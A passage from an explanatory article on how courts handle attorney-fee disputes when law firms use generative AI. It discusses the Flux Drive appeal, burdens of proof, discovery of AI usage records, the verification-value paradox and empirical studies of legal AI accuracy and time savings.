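Flux Drive had 14 days to ask the panel or the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case, which put the ordinary deadline at 13 November 2026. No petition had been reported by early December, but one would appear first on the court's docket and might never make the news. A petition would have been unlikely to succeed, at least on the AI point. Full appeals courts mostly rehear cases that raise important legal questions or conflicts between their own decisions, and a unanimous finding that one party lacked evidence does not raise either issue.

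Flux Drive could also ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The usual 90-day deadline is 28 January 2027, or later if the plaintiffs obtained an extension or filed a timely rehearing petition. The Supreme Court accepts very few cases and is unlikely to take a dispute over the size of a fee award under one state's statute.

As of early December, no later decision was known to cite *Flux Drive*. That is not surprising after five weeks, since judges usually wait for both sides' written arguments before ruling on a new fee request.

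## Who must prove that a bill is too high

In an American fee dispute, the party asking for fees must first document its hours and rates. The other side needs evidence of its own only after that. Colliander writes that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a bill is inflated, which fairly summarizes why Flux Drive lost but omits the requesting party's initial burden.

### How the burden moves

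A party claiming fees must show that it is entitled to them and document the hours and rates. The Supreme Court set out this basic rule in *Hensley v. Eckerhart*, a suit by patients at a Missouri state hospital over their treatment and living conditions, which they won on most points. If the records are poor, the judge may reduce the award. The winning lawyers should also exercise "billing judgment" by leaving out hours they would not charge to their own client.

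Colorado's courts borrowed the lodestar formula from *Hensley*, so much the same method applies under the Colorado fee statute.

The Tenth Circuit has described the claimant's duty in stricter terms. In *Case v. Unified School District No. 233* (1998), it required "meticulous, contemporaneous time records". The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, applying that rule, also considers whether the time spent on a task was reasonable given the complexity of the case, the lawyer's experience and the opponent's maneuvers. In *New Mexico Oncology and Hematology Consultants, Ltd. v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services*, a federal judge relied on an older Tenth Circuit decision, *Mares v. Credit Bureau of Raton* (1986), for the rule that the claimant must prove the reasonableness of "each dollar, each hour, above zero".

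Colorado's courts strongly presume that the lodestar is reasonable, even though *Mares* on its own would suggest that every doubt counts against the law firm. In *Gates v. Deukmejian* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states said that the party opposing the fees has a "burden of rebuttal" against such a presumption and must submit evidence that challenges the hours.

"Burden of proof" can therefore mean two things here. The claimant must always persuade the judge that the fee is reasonable, but the duty to produce evidence passes to the objector once the claimant has filed adequate records. Flux Drive needed evidence once the district judge had accepted Brownstein's time records. If those records had been vague, the judge could have cut hours even with no evidence from Flux Drive.

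### Whether this is fair when the firm used AI

It is reasonable to make the objector answer with evidence. It has the billing records, and its own lawyers worked on the other side of the same motions, so they have a decent idea of what the work involved. If the winning firm had to rule out every possible saving, it would have to prove that no software, template or colleague could have done each task faster, which no firm could do at a sensible cost.

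The Supreme Court warned in *Hensley* that a fee request "should not result in a second major litigation". The Colorado statute has a similar aim. According to *Goode v. Gaia, Inc*, a federal decision applying it, the legislature wanted to discourage unnecessary litigation of tort claims. A long dispute over software logs after a court has dismissed the claims would run against that aim.

When lawyers use AI, their time records leave out facts that an objector needs. An entry for six hours of research on personal jurisdiction looks the same whether the lawyer spent six hours reading cases, spent six hours checking a memo that an AI tool wrote in two minutes, or checked that memo in one hour and recorded six. The firm knows which tool its lawyers used, for which task and for how long, but its opponent usually doesn't. None of the rules on time records requires lawyers to record this information.

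The Supreme Court gave some support to a party in this position in *Campbell v. United States* (1961), when it said that a litigant does not ordinarily have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". But it declined to treat this as a general rule in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). It held that parents who challenge a school's plan for a disabled child must prove their case, although the school knows more about the plan than they do. One reason was that federal law already gives those parents a right to see the school's records.

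That reasoning suggests that an objector who lacks information should get access to it, and that the burden of proof can stay where it is. But a party in Flux Drive's position has no general right to see an opponent's AI records, though some companies now require their own law firms to disclose AI use.

The missing records matter most to an objector who suspects that the firm billed for hours it didn't work because AI had saved the time. But an objector who argues only that the work took too long can rely on a litigator to read the finished brief and estimate how long it should have taken.

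A judge could close most of the gap by requiring every party that claims fees to state, in the affidavit it already files, which tasks its lawyers did with generative AI. This would take only a few lines and give the objector a starting point for challenging the bill. It would also fit well with the claimant's duty to document its hours.

### Comparisons and experts

Without such a statement, the easiest evidence to get is probably a comparison with other bills. Parties file their bills when they ask for fees, and many of these filings are public, so an objector can look up what other firms, or the same firm, charged for a similar motion in the same court. The comparison is rough because no two cases are alike, and a bill from 2021 mostly shows how long the work took without generative AI. But if a firm now says it uses AI for research, and its hours for one kind of motion have not changed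 in five years, a judge might reasonably ask why.

A billing expert can give a more precise estimate, but the cost is a serious problem in a case as small as Flux Drive's. Suppose AI should have reduced the first award of $114,663 by 10 percent, or about $11,466. An expert who spends 15 hours on a report at $600 an hour costs $9,000. If the winning side's lawyers then spend 8 hours answering it at $500 an hour, that adds $4,000.

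The objector may have to pay for that answer as well. The Tenth Circuit said in *Cummins v. Campbell* (1994) that a party can generally recover fees for the work of claiming fees. If the judge accepts the expert's whole estimate but still awards the $4,000, the objector is $1,534 worse off than if it had not objected. A judge can refuse fees for the part of a fee dispute that the claimant lost, but the objector can't count on that.

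So requiring objectors to bring evidence is harsher in small cases than in large ones. A party facing a bill of $10 million could easily afford the same expert at roughly the same price.

### Asking for the firm's AI records

Law firms probably already have some of the missing information. Thomson Reuters' *ILTACON 2026 reading the meter* (2026), which covers a legal technology conference, describes firms with many AI programs, each with its own consumption meter. At one session, about one attendee in six worked for an organization with 20 or more AI tools in use or under evaluation.

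Usage data collected for software billing doesn't show how much time was saved, though. It may count tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers often charge, and a high count can come from one useful memo or five bad ones. Some tools may not record which client's case they were used for. Lawyers' prompts would be more informative, but they can reveal legal strategy, which American courts usually protect from the other side.

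An objector would have a better chance by asking only for the dates on which lawyers used an AI tool for the case, the name of the tool and the time entries that cover the work. Even this request would need the judge's permission. The committee that drafted the federal rule on fee motions expected judges to allow formal requests for evidence only rarely.

A narrow request of this kind, though not about AI, saved the paying side almost $300,000 in a Colorado highway dispute. AECOM Technical Services had designed express lanes on the C-470 highway for a joint venture called Flatiron | AECOM. The designer sued over unpaid work, the joint venture countersued for far more, and a jury sided with the designer in 2024. Their contract required the joint venture to pay the designer's reasonable legal fees.

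The joint venture suspected that the bill included work on the designer's own claim, although the designer had said it was not seeking fees for that work. Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado writes in *AECOM Technical Services, Inc. v. Flatiron AECOM, LLC* that he allowed limited discovery, in which one party obtains evidence from another, to make sure the designer was not charging for that work. The designer then withdrew $282,294.65 for work on its own claim and $16,325.50 for a separate state case.

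The joint venture succeeded because it had a specific statement to test. Flux Drive may have had one too, since the Rong Defendants said that lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research. Someone at Brownstein must have been able to identify that research to say this. If the defendants said it while the case was before the trial judge, Flux Drive could have asked which time entries the statement referred to. Neither Colliander nor Lee reports that Flux Drive asked.

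### When a judge will hold a hearing

The joint venture also wanted an evidentiary hearing, where it could question the designer's fee expert. The Tenth Circuit had said in *Cramer v. United States* (1995) that a hearing is generally preferable, and may be necessary, when the judge can't resolve a factual dispute about fees without one. Martínez refused because the written record was enough to decide the issue.

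Another judge of the same court took a different view in *Order re Attorney’s Fees*, a patent case that Sling TV, Dish and related companies had won. The judge decided that they deserved fees but wanted more information, and probably a hearing, before setting the amount. (The federal patent appeals court set aside the fee award in 2024.)

Neither order is much help to a party that has no evidence. A hearing helps a judge choose between conflicting accounts of the work. If the firm has filed sworn time records and the objector has filed only an argument that AI is fast, the judge has just one account and little reason to call witnesses. An objector who wants a hearing should therefore file an affidavit first and explain what live questioning would add to it.

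The AECOM order also suggests how strictly judges hold claimants to their own duties. A local rule requires a summary of qualifications for everyone whose time is billed, and the designer's first request left it out for 19 people. The joint venture asked for a cut of $1,580,817.79. Martínez called that grossly disproportionate and cut $31,272, for the seven people he still had too little information about. He awarded the designer $8,293,733.56, about 83 percent of what it had asked for. The joint venture had argued for at most $3.6 million.

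Martínez also noted that the Tenth Circuit examines fees owed under a contract less closely than fees owed under a federal fee-shifting statute. Under a contract, a client is less likely to lose its fees because its lawyer failed to describe specific tasks. Flux Drive owed its fees under a state statute, which is neither a contract nor a federal statute, but it could still have argued for the closer examination.

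The Tenth Circuit upheld the designer's judgment on 14 August 2026. The grounds of appeal in Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Court of Appeals opinions for August 14* (2026) concern the joint venture's late attempt to concede the designer's claim, the contract's rules on changes to the work, the jury instructions and some fraud claims that came too late. None concerns legal fees, so the appeal seems to have left the fee order unchanged. Martínez's refusal of a hearing stands, but it does not bind anyone in a later case because it is a trial judge's decision.

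### One time entry and two objections

The difference between a general and a specific objection is easiest to see with an invented entry. Suppose a bill contains this line:

*14 March. Associate. Research personal jurisdiction; draft argument for motion to dismiss. 11.0 hours at $400: $4,400.*

One opponent writes that the firm used AI, that AI makes research much faster, and that the judge should halve the 11-hour entry. This gives the judge little basis for a reduction, because the work might have taken 18 hours without AI, and the 11 hours would then already include the saving. The opponent also doesn't explain why the right reduction is half rather than a tenth.

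A better-prepared opponent files an affidavit from a litigator who regularly writes such motions with AI tools. She has read the finished argument, which is eight pages long and cites 12 cases. She allows 7 hours for the work: 2 for research, 2 for reading and checking the cases, and 3 for drafting. She also attaches a brief that the same firm filed in January, three pages of which are nearly identical to the argument. The opponent asks the judge to take off 4 hours, or $1,600.

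The firm might answer that a loan to someone in Colorado raised a point the January brief did not cover, which took an extra 2 hours. The judge can then decide how much of the explanation to accept and might cut 2 hours, or $800, from the bill. The opponent does not have to find out which AI tool the associate used.

Saving $800 would not cover the cost of the affidavit. Getting one makes sense only if the same litigator reviews all the large research and drafting entries and the total savings exceed that cost.

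### Rulings in other disputes about AI and cost

Judges have also wanted specific evidence in AI disputes that did not involve a finished bill. Justice Richards's English ruling on AI and a disclosure budget very probably comes from a dispute between David Parsons and Convatec, a medical products company. The High Court's companion judgment, *David Parsons v Convatec Limited* (2026), is dated 16 February.

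According to *Parsons v Convatec Limited* (2026), a case note from the London barristers' chambers 11 South Square, Parsons said that several patents and inventions had each brought the company an "outstanding benefit". He also argued that the judge should consider the parties' finances when approving their budgets. Richards disagreed, and added that he would have refused the adjustments anyway, because Parsons had chosen to bring a very large claim in the High Court and Convatec was likely to need substantial sums for disclosure to defend itself.

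Lee's comparison with the Tenth Circuit suggests that Richards, too, lacked evidence of how much AI would save. A party challenging a budget could provide such evidence by comparing a document-review supplier's quotation with the other side's estimate for the same number of documents.

It would also have to say which part of the budget should fall. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that generative AI has made this stage of a lawsuit faster and sometimes cheaper, but that collecting and storing huge amounts of data is still expensive. A general claim that AI is cheap doesn't distinguish the cost of reading documents from the cost of gathering them.

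The California case *Schulte v. LinkedIn* is closer to Flux Drive's practical problem because it concerned access to information about an opponent's AI tool. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolizing a market. LinkedIn planned to search its files with 25 sets of search terms and then use a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to identify which of the documents found it had to hand over.

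The subscribers asked for the tool's error rate, the number of people checking its work, and an estimate of how many relevant documents it had wrongly set aside (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because LinkedIn had already disclosed that it was using the tool, which was all that an earlier order in the case required. To get more, the subscribers had to identify a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn had produced, and they could point only to the size of the collection, some 204,444 documents.

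If judges applied this test to legal bills, an objector would need evidence of a problem to obtain the AI records, but might need those records to find the evidence. There is a good argument that *Schulte* should not apply to fee disputes. Beeler relied on the principle that questions about how an opponent searched its files are usually irrelevant to the merits of the case. In a fee dispute, the judge has to decide how the lawyers spent their time, and the party claiming fees must document it. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) also notes that the ruling doesn't bind other judges.

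Parties can avoid this kind of dispute by agreeing on disclosure beforehand. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed in advance how they would use generative AI to review documents. A similar agreement about legal fees would be harder to reach, because early in a lawsuit neither side knows who will pay, and both may prefer to keep their working methods private.

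In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), the court ruled against the party seeking fees. The Cuddy Law Firm had won two administrative cases for the parent of a child with disabilities and asked for $113,484.62. To support its hourly rates, it cited several surveys of lawyers' fees and offered ChatGPT's answers as a "cross-check". According to Above the Law, the firm argued that parents looking for a lawyer would increasingly ask ChatGPT what one costs.

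Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the ChatGPT evidence entirely. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Use ChatGPT to Add Up Fees, Judge Faults Their Math* quotes his main complaints, which were that the firm had not said what information ChatGPT relied on, or whether it had considered the many earlier decisions in which New York judges found this firm's rates too high. He also mentioned recent cases in which ChatGPT had invented court decisions. Above the Law reasonably objects that invented cases were a separate problem, since a bad estimate of market rates can come from real data.

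Engelmayer awarded $53,050.13, less than half of the request. The firm's use of ChatGPT was one reason for the reduction, but probably not the main one. Law360's *Law Firm Scolded For 'Misbegotten' ChatGPT Use In Fees Bid* reports that he also found no sign of novel or complex issues. In one of the two cases, the city had conceded its failure and did not oppose the parent's request. The hearing in the other case was short.

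Engelmayer left room for AI evidence if the tool became much more reliable, and AI models have improved enormously since early 2024. The other problem was that nobody could check what the answer was based on, and better models don't fix that. A party that asked a chatbot today how long a motion to dismiss should take, and filed only its answer, would have the same problem. It would do better to file the comparable bills and show the judge how the estimate follows from them.

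## Whether AI saves lawyers time once its output is checked

Any estimate of the hours AI should have saved has to allow for the time lawyers spend checking its output. Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that this checking often cancels out the saving. If he is right, even an excellent billing expert might find few hours to cut for a party in Flux Drive's position, but otherwise a challenger with better evidence than Flux Drive's could expect a real reduction in fees.

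### Yuvaraj's argument

Yuvaraj starts from two flaws in generative AI, which the lawyer Stephen Embry discusses in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. First, a model learns patterns in its training text rather than the facts behind it, so a false statement can look just as good as a true one. Second, users can't see how the model got from their question to its answer. Yuvaraj expects neither flaw to go away soon.

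His other premise is that lawyers owe duties of honesty to the court and to their clients, and that mistakes in their work can be very expensive. He concludes that lawyers must manually check whatever a tool produces. He doesn't think automated checkers solve the problem, because they may have the same two flaws.

The value of AI to a lawyer is then:

net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

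The efficiency gain includes savings in time, salaries and the firm's other resources. The verification cost is what it takes to check the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Yuvaraj claims that as the efficiency gain rises, the need for verification rises correspondingly, so the net value is "often negligible". In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review, the tasks that AI companies advertise most.

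Checking AI output is light work for low-stakes tasks and heavy work for core legal tasks, according to a Law Journal Newsletters article (2026) by Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal. eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) summarizes the point as a bottleneck, since a tool can produce text almost instantly but someone with the right skills still has to verify it. A brief arguing that a Colorado court has no power over two people in Illinois needs much more checking than an email to arrange a meeting, and most of Brownstein's work for the Rong Defendants was probably closer to the brief.

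Nobody seriously disputes the formula, which is just bookkeeping, but the word "correspondingly" is doubtful. Yuvaraj reasonably argues that checking becomes more important as lawyers rely more on AI, because an undetected mistake can do more damage, but this doesn't mean that checking takes longer. Looking up a case takes about as long in a $10 million lawsuit as in a $10,000 one, although a careful lawyer may read the case more slowly when more money is at stake.

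Faster drafting could create more checking because AI can produce more text. A lawyer who would have cited 15 cases may get a draft that cites 40, and must then check or delete the other 25. The lawyer can avoid much of this by asking for a shorter draft.

### The break-even point

For a dispute about hours, the useful version of the formula is a comparison of two totals. AI saves time only if

time using the tool + time checking and correcting < time without the tool

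Suppose a research task takes 10 hours without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends 2 hours writing prompts and putting the results into a memo, and then 5 hours checking it. The total is 7 hours, which saves 3. The result depends heavily on the checking time:

| Time with the tool | Time checking | Total | Compared with 10 hours unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | Saves 7 hours |
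| 2 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours | Saves 3 hours |
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | No difference |
| 2 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours | Costs 2 extra hours |

Embry has a similar example, in which AI does 10 hours of research and returns about 25 citations. The lawyer must check that every case exists and that it stands for what the tool says it does, which Embry thinks could take eight hours or more. On the numbers in the table, eight hours is the break-even point, and it allows about 19 minutes per citation. That is plenty of time to find a case and read the relevant page, but not enough to read a long opinion in full and look for later decisions that changed the law. So whether AI saves time here depends mostly on how many of the cases need a full reading.

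*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives an example of what a full reading involves. A client facing a criminal charge in Kansas sends his lawyer a promising Tennessee ruling that a chatbot found. The lawyer has to work out what the Tennessee court decided, whether Kansas courts follow the same rule and how similar the facts are. Davies, a practicing lawyer, sometimes receives 20 pages of AI research from a client with one question, and checking it all can add to the client's bill. Most of that research wasn't needed, so AI adds hours in this case.

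The table leaves out the possibility that the memo is so bad that the lawyer has to start again and do the full 10 hours unaided. If this happens with probability *q*, the average time with AI is 7 + 10*q* hours, which is less than 10 only if *q* is below 30 percent. Most errors take less time to fix, because the lawyer can delete a bad citation and keep the rest.

The comparison also shows how a firm could overcharge without falsifying anything. The 10 hours of unaided research already include reading the cases. If a firm billed 10 hours as its normal charge for the research and added 5 hours for "AI verification", it would charge the paying side twice for some of that reading. A judge should compare the full 15 hours with the 10 hours the research would take without AI.

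The lodestar also depends on hourly rates, so AI can reduce the hours and still raise the bill. Suppose a junior lawyer at $300 an hour would have done the 10 hours of research, for $3,000. With AI, the junior lawyer spends 2 hours and a partner at $600 an hour spends 5 hours checking. The work takes 7 hours and costs $3,600. An opponent's best objection would be that the junior lawyer could have done most of the checking, regardless of how fast the AI is.

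Lawyers can also choose which parts of a task to give to AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists five options for a lawyer whose tool is costly to check:

- turn down the work
- do it without the tool
- split it up and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and its output can be checked
- use the tool and check everything, even if that means redoing the work
- check what can be checked and accept the remaining risk

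Yuvaraj's paradox holds almost by definition in the fourth option. The third is usually much better. In the Rong Defendants' case, for example, a lawyer could have asked a tool to find every mention of Rong in the transcript of Sparks's deposition, checked each of those pages, and searched for the case law herself.

### The case against the paradox

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, objects mainly that Yuvaraj has no measurements, and in particular no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways. This is a fair objection to a claim about time. The critique also points out that lawyers have always had to check junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and each other's drafts, so much of the "verification cost" is ordinary legal work.

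That second objection helps Yuvaraj's opponents less than it seems to. If a partner already checks a junior lawyer's memo, replacing the junior lawyer with AI would save a lot of time, provided the partner's check took about as long as before. But the partner could trust the junior lawyer to have opened the cases. If nobody has opened them, the partner has to check the memo more thoroughly, which uses up some of the time saved.

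The critic also argues that Yuvaraj relies on old studies, that lawyers shouldn't use general chatbots for research anyway, and that people make mistakes too. The critic says many litigators reuse old arguments without reading the cases cited in them. If so, AI will save some lawyers very little time, because they were already skipping the slow work of reading those cases.

A British lawyer with more than 30 years' experience disagreed in the comments. He thought it obvious that AI research takes longer to check, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and citation indexes don't cause. But a lawyer drafting a brief doesn't need to look for long, because they can drop any case that isn't in the database under its name or citation.

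His comment about omissions raises more doubt about whether AI saves time. A lawyer can check what is in a memo by reading the sources it cites, but this will not reveal an important case that the tool missed. The only complete check is to redo the research, which brings the verification time close to the original 10 hours. In practice, lawyers do less, such as running a few searches of their own and looking at which later decisions cite the main cases. How much checking is enough is a matter of professional judgment, and two honest lawyers could differ by several hours.

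### What the trials measured

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized controlled trial of AI assistance with legal analysis, though its participants were law students rather than lawyers. The researchers randomly assigned them to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them, and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 were much faster on all the tasks, but their work was only slightly better, and not consistently.

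*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool with 127 students at the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, works through a problem before answering. Each student did six tasks, two without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, in random combinations. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract or a legal memo, and analyzing a complaint. Working lawyers helped develop them, according to Michigan's law school magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025).

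LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results of the working paper:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time (five of six tasks) | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Improvement in quality (four of six tasks) | 8–15% | about 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism, and came mainly in litigation tasks. Neither tool improved a non-disclosure agreement. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analyzed a single document they had been given. That exception fits the advice to give AI the parts of a job that are easy to check.

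The trial also found larger gains in productivity, up to 140 percent in the working paper and 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks in the published article. These are not reductions in hours. Someone who finishes each task in 37 percent less time can do about 59 percent more tasks per day (1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.59), so the higher figures must include something besides speed, presumably better work. Because a reasonable fee depends on the hours, the 12 to 37 percent range is more relevant to fees.

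If a saving of this size carried over to a motion that takes 40 hours without AI, the motion would take about 25 to 35 hours. That is a meaningful reduction, but much smaller than some AI companies' claims suggest.

The trial measured how long students took to complete each assignment, which should include any checking they did before handing it in, but it is unclear how much they did. They didn't catch everything, because 14 hallucinations remained in the submitted work. If every student finished every task, there were 254 submissions for each tool, so even o1-preview averaged no more than one hallucination per 23 submissions. That rate is low for a student exercise but would be alarming at a law firm, where one invented case in a brief can lead to a sanction.

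A lawyer would therefore have to add some checking to the students' times. On a task that takes 10 hours without AI, o1-preview would save between 1.2 and 2.8 hours and Vincent between 1.4 and 3.7. The extra checking probably wouldn't use up that saving on a task with few citations, such as a letter to a client, but it easily could on a research memo if the saving was at the lower end of the range. The trial is evidence against the paradox as a general rule, but the paradox could still hold for the kind of work that courts see most.

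Another reason for caution in applying the numbers to a law firm's bill is that experienced lawyers work differently from students. They may need less help from AI because they already know the law, or they may get more out of it because they spot mistakes faster. A newer trial by Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, which Midwest Frontier AI describes, also used about 100 second- and third-year law students. Two law firms and the two law schools funded *AI-Powered Lawyering*, and OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

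The tools are also old. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments, lists the trial's dates as 1 October to 4 November 2024. Current models are far more capable than o1-preview, so the trial very likely understates how fast a lawyer could produce a draft today.

However, the age of the tools is an advantage for the fee award in *Flux Drive*. The Rong Defendants filed their motion to dismiss soon after the suit began in 2024, so the hours spent on it have to be reasonable by the standards of that time, and the trial tested tools from about the same period. An expert who based an estimate on late-2026 models would be judging the firm by software it could not have bought.

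### How often legal research tools are wrong

Yuvaraj and Davies both rely on a study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* for the claim that even tools made for lawyers are often wrong. Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested three specialized research tools and found that they gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions.

An answer also counted as wrong if it cited a real case for something the case does not support, so many of these errors were not invented cases. The researchers deliberately included difficult questions, some of which rested on false assumptions, so a lawyer asking routine questions would probably have seen fewer errors. The tests were run in 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current tools. Lawyers who cite the study in late 2026, as Davies does, should at least mention this.

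*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by one of the trial's researchers, raises another objection to this kind of test. It argues for comparing lawyers who use AI with similar lawyers who don't, instead of asking how well AI performs legal tasks on its own. That is the right comparison for a dispute about fees, because a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time could still save hours if its mistakes were quick to find.

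Lower error rates reduce checking time less than one might expect. Suppose a brief depends on the answers to ten separate questions. If each answer has a 17 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent. If the error rate per question falls to 2 percent, the chance is still about 18 percent. The lawyer will have far fewer mistakes to correct, but no responsible lawyer would file a brief with that much risk of a false statement of law. She still has to check all ten answers, because she doesn't know which, if any, are wrong.

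Checking would be easier if the tool flagged the answers most likely to be wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of leading models on Indian law, gives some reason to doubt that it can. The models did well on established principles of contract law and on older cases. They did badly on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act, and the rate of errors made with high confidence reached 31.7 percent. A lawyer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed these errors. The researchers also surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across invented citations before reported checking more often.

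### Whether software can do the checking

Yuvaraj's argument would be weaker if lawyers could use another AI tool to do the checking, since verification would then take less time, as drafting does. A database search can already show whether a cited case exists, which is the easiest part to check. Finding out whether the case supports the sentence that cites it takes longer.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026), who works at Bloomberg and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, tested how well AI can judge whether a citation supports the text it accompanies. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs and deliberately introduced errors into some of them. In the easy version, the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case. In a harder one, it pointed to another case from the same document. In the hardest, the case was right but the page number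 was wrong, so the cited page might discuss a different issue. The test covered fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those in briefs. When they missed one, it was usually because they took a page on the right topic as support. Telling them to check the exact page helped, but also made them reject more correct citations.

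A model that catches more wrong pages can also flag more correct citations, and this trade-off affects a lawyer's time. In the ordinary test, GPT-4o found more of the wrong pages in court opinions than any other model, but it also flagged about 35 percent of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4 percent, but it found the fewest wrong pages.

GPT-5.4, set to reason at length before answering, caught 82 percent of the wrong page citations in briefs and wrongly flagged about 14 percent of the correct ones. In a brief with 25 page citations, 5 of them wrong (a deliberately high number), it would flag about 4 of the wrong citations and 3 of the correct ones. A lawyer who read only the 7 flagged pages would save most of the checking time but file a brief with one wrong citation. To find that one, she would have to read the other 18 pages too, and the software would have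 saved her almost no time.

Verma did not claim that the artificial errors in his test match the ones AI makes when it drafts a brief, and a wrong page number is often less serious than citing a case that says the opposite of what the lawyer claims. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with the expected answers 84 to 88 percent of the time, so some of the supposed errors were debatable. All fourteen configurations are older than the strongest models now available, but Verma found that newer and larger models did not reliably do better, so it is risky to assume that the problem has since been solved.

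The evidence so far seems to favor a weaker version of the paradox, in which AI saves time on much legal work but checking considerably reduces the saving when the work depends on many citations. Yuvaraj's stronger claim, that AI's net value is often negligible, is plausible for some court filings but not well supported for legal work in general.

### Why the Tenth Circuit insists on checking

The Tenth Circuit had recently dealt with three cases, within about four months, in which people submitted invented citations without checking them: *Moore v. City of Del City* in December 2025, *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* in February 2026 and *Biglow v. Dell* in March.

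The Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports that the judges in *Amarsingh* acknowledged the lawyer's remorse over her unverified citations and would not dismiss her appeal over them. But they decided that citing nonexistent cases broke the rule against frivolous arguments. Judge Harris Hartz called her failings "quite serious" and wrote that they deserved "a significant sanction".

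The $1,000 went to the other side, which makes sense because an unchecked brief makes extra work for the opponent. Amarsingh could have found in a minute or two that a case was missing from the database and deleted it. But before telling a court that the other side has invented a case, a lawyer will want to try different spellings, look up the citation in other databases and check whether the case is simply unpublished. So when one lawyer saves a few minutes by not checking, the other side's lawyers may spend an hour or more, and the judges' staff have to look as well. In a case with fee-shifting, the party whose lawyer didn't check could end up paying for that hour.

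The human-review certificate in the court's proposed filing rule would cover citations, quotations and legal analysis, which take very different amounts of time to check. Confirming that a case exists is quick. Checking a quotation means finding the page and comparing the words. Checking the analysis takes longest because a lawyer has to read enough of the case to know what the judges decided and why, which is also the task Verma's models performed worst on.

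The requirement that a *human* do the checking would set a minimum for the time it takes. A firm could use software to find likely errors first, but a lawyer could not rely on the software's answer to sign the certificate, however accurate the software became. In the break-even calculation above, the 5 hours of checking might fall to 3 or 2 as tools improve, but not to zero. A billing expert estimating the time for a Tenth Circuit filing would have to include this minimum.

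A federal appeals court must give the public notice and a chance to comment before it adopts a rule of this kind. Until then, lawyers' duties come from the existing rules on ethics and frivolous arguments. If adopted, the rule would apply only to documents filed with the Tenth Circuit itself. The motion that got the Rong Defendants out of the case was filed in the district court, so the certificate would not have covered the research behind it.

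## Who should benefit when AI makes legal work cheaper

If AI saves time even after lawyers have checked its output, who benefits depends largely on who pays for the work. A company that hires a law firm can bargain over the price in advance. A losing opponent such as Flux Drive has no say in which firm the other side hires or on what terms, and can only ask a judge to find the bill unreasonable. Someone without a lawyer does the work alone and may have to buy an AI tool.

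### What lawyers may charge their own clients

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, issued the main American guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion applies the ABA's model rule that a lawyer's fee must be reasonable. It is only advice, since each state sets its own ethics rules, but most states follow the ABA's model rules closely.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. If she takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the facts for a court filing, she can bill those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not the hours she would have needed without the tool. The ABA had taken the same position in Formal Opinion 93-379 (1993), which says lawyers who reuse a document they wrote for an earlier client may not charge the new client for hours the earlier one already paid for.

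A flat fee is one price for the whole job, however long it takes. Opinion 512 warns that if AI makes a job much faster, it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee. Suppose a firm charges $5,000 for a standard contract that used to take 10 hours and now takes 2. The opinion suggests that $5,000 could be too much, but it gives no formula for a fair price. The flat-fee rule is probably the opinion's most debatable, because a firm that agrees to a flat fee accepts the loss if the job runs long and normally expects to keep the gain if it goes quickly.

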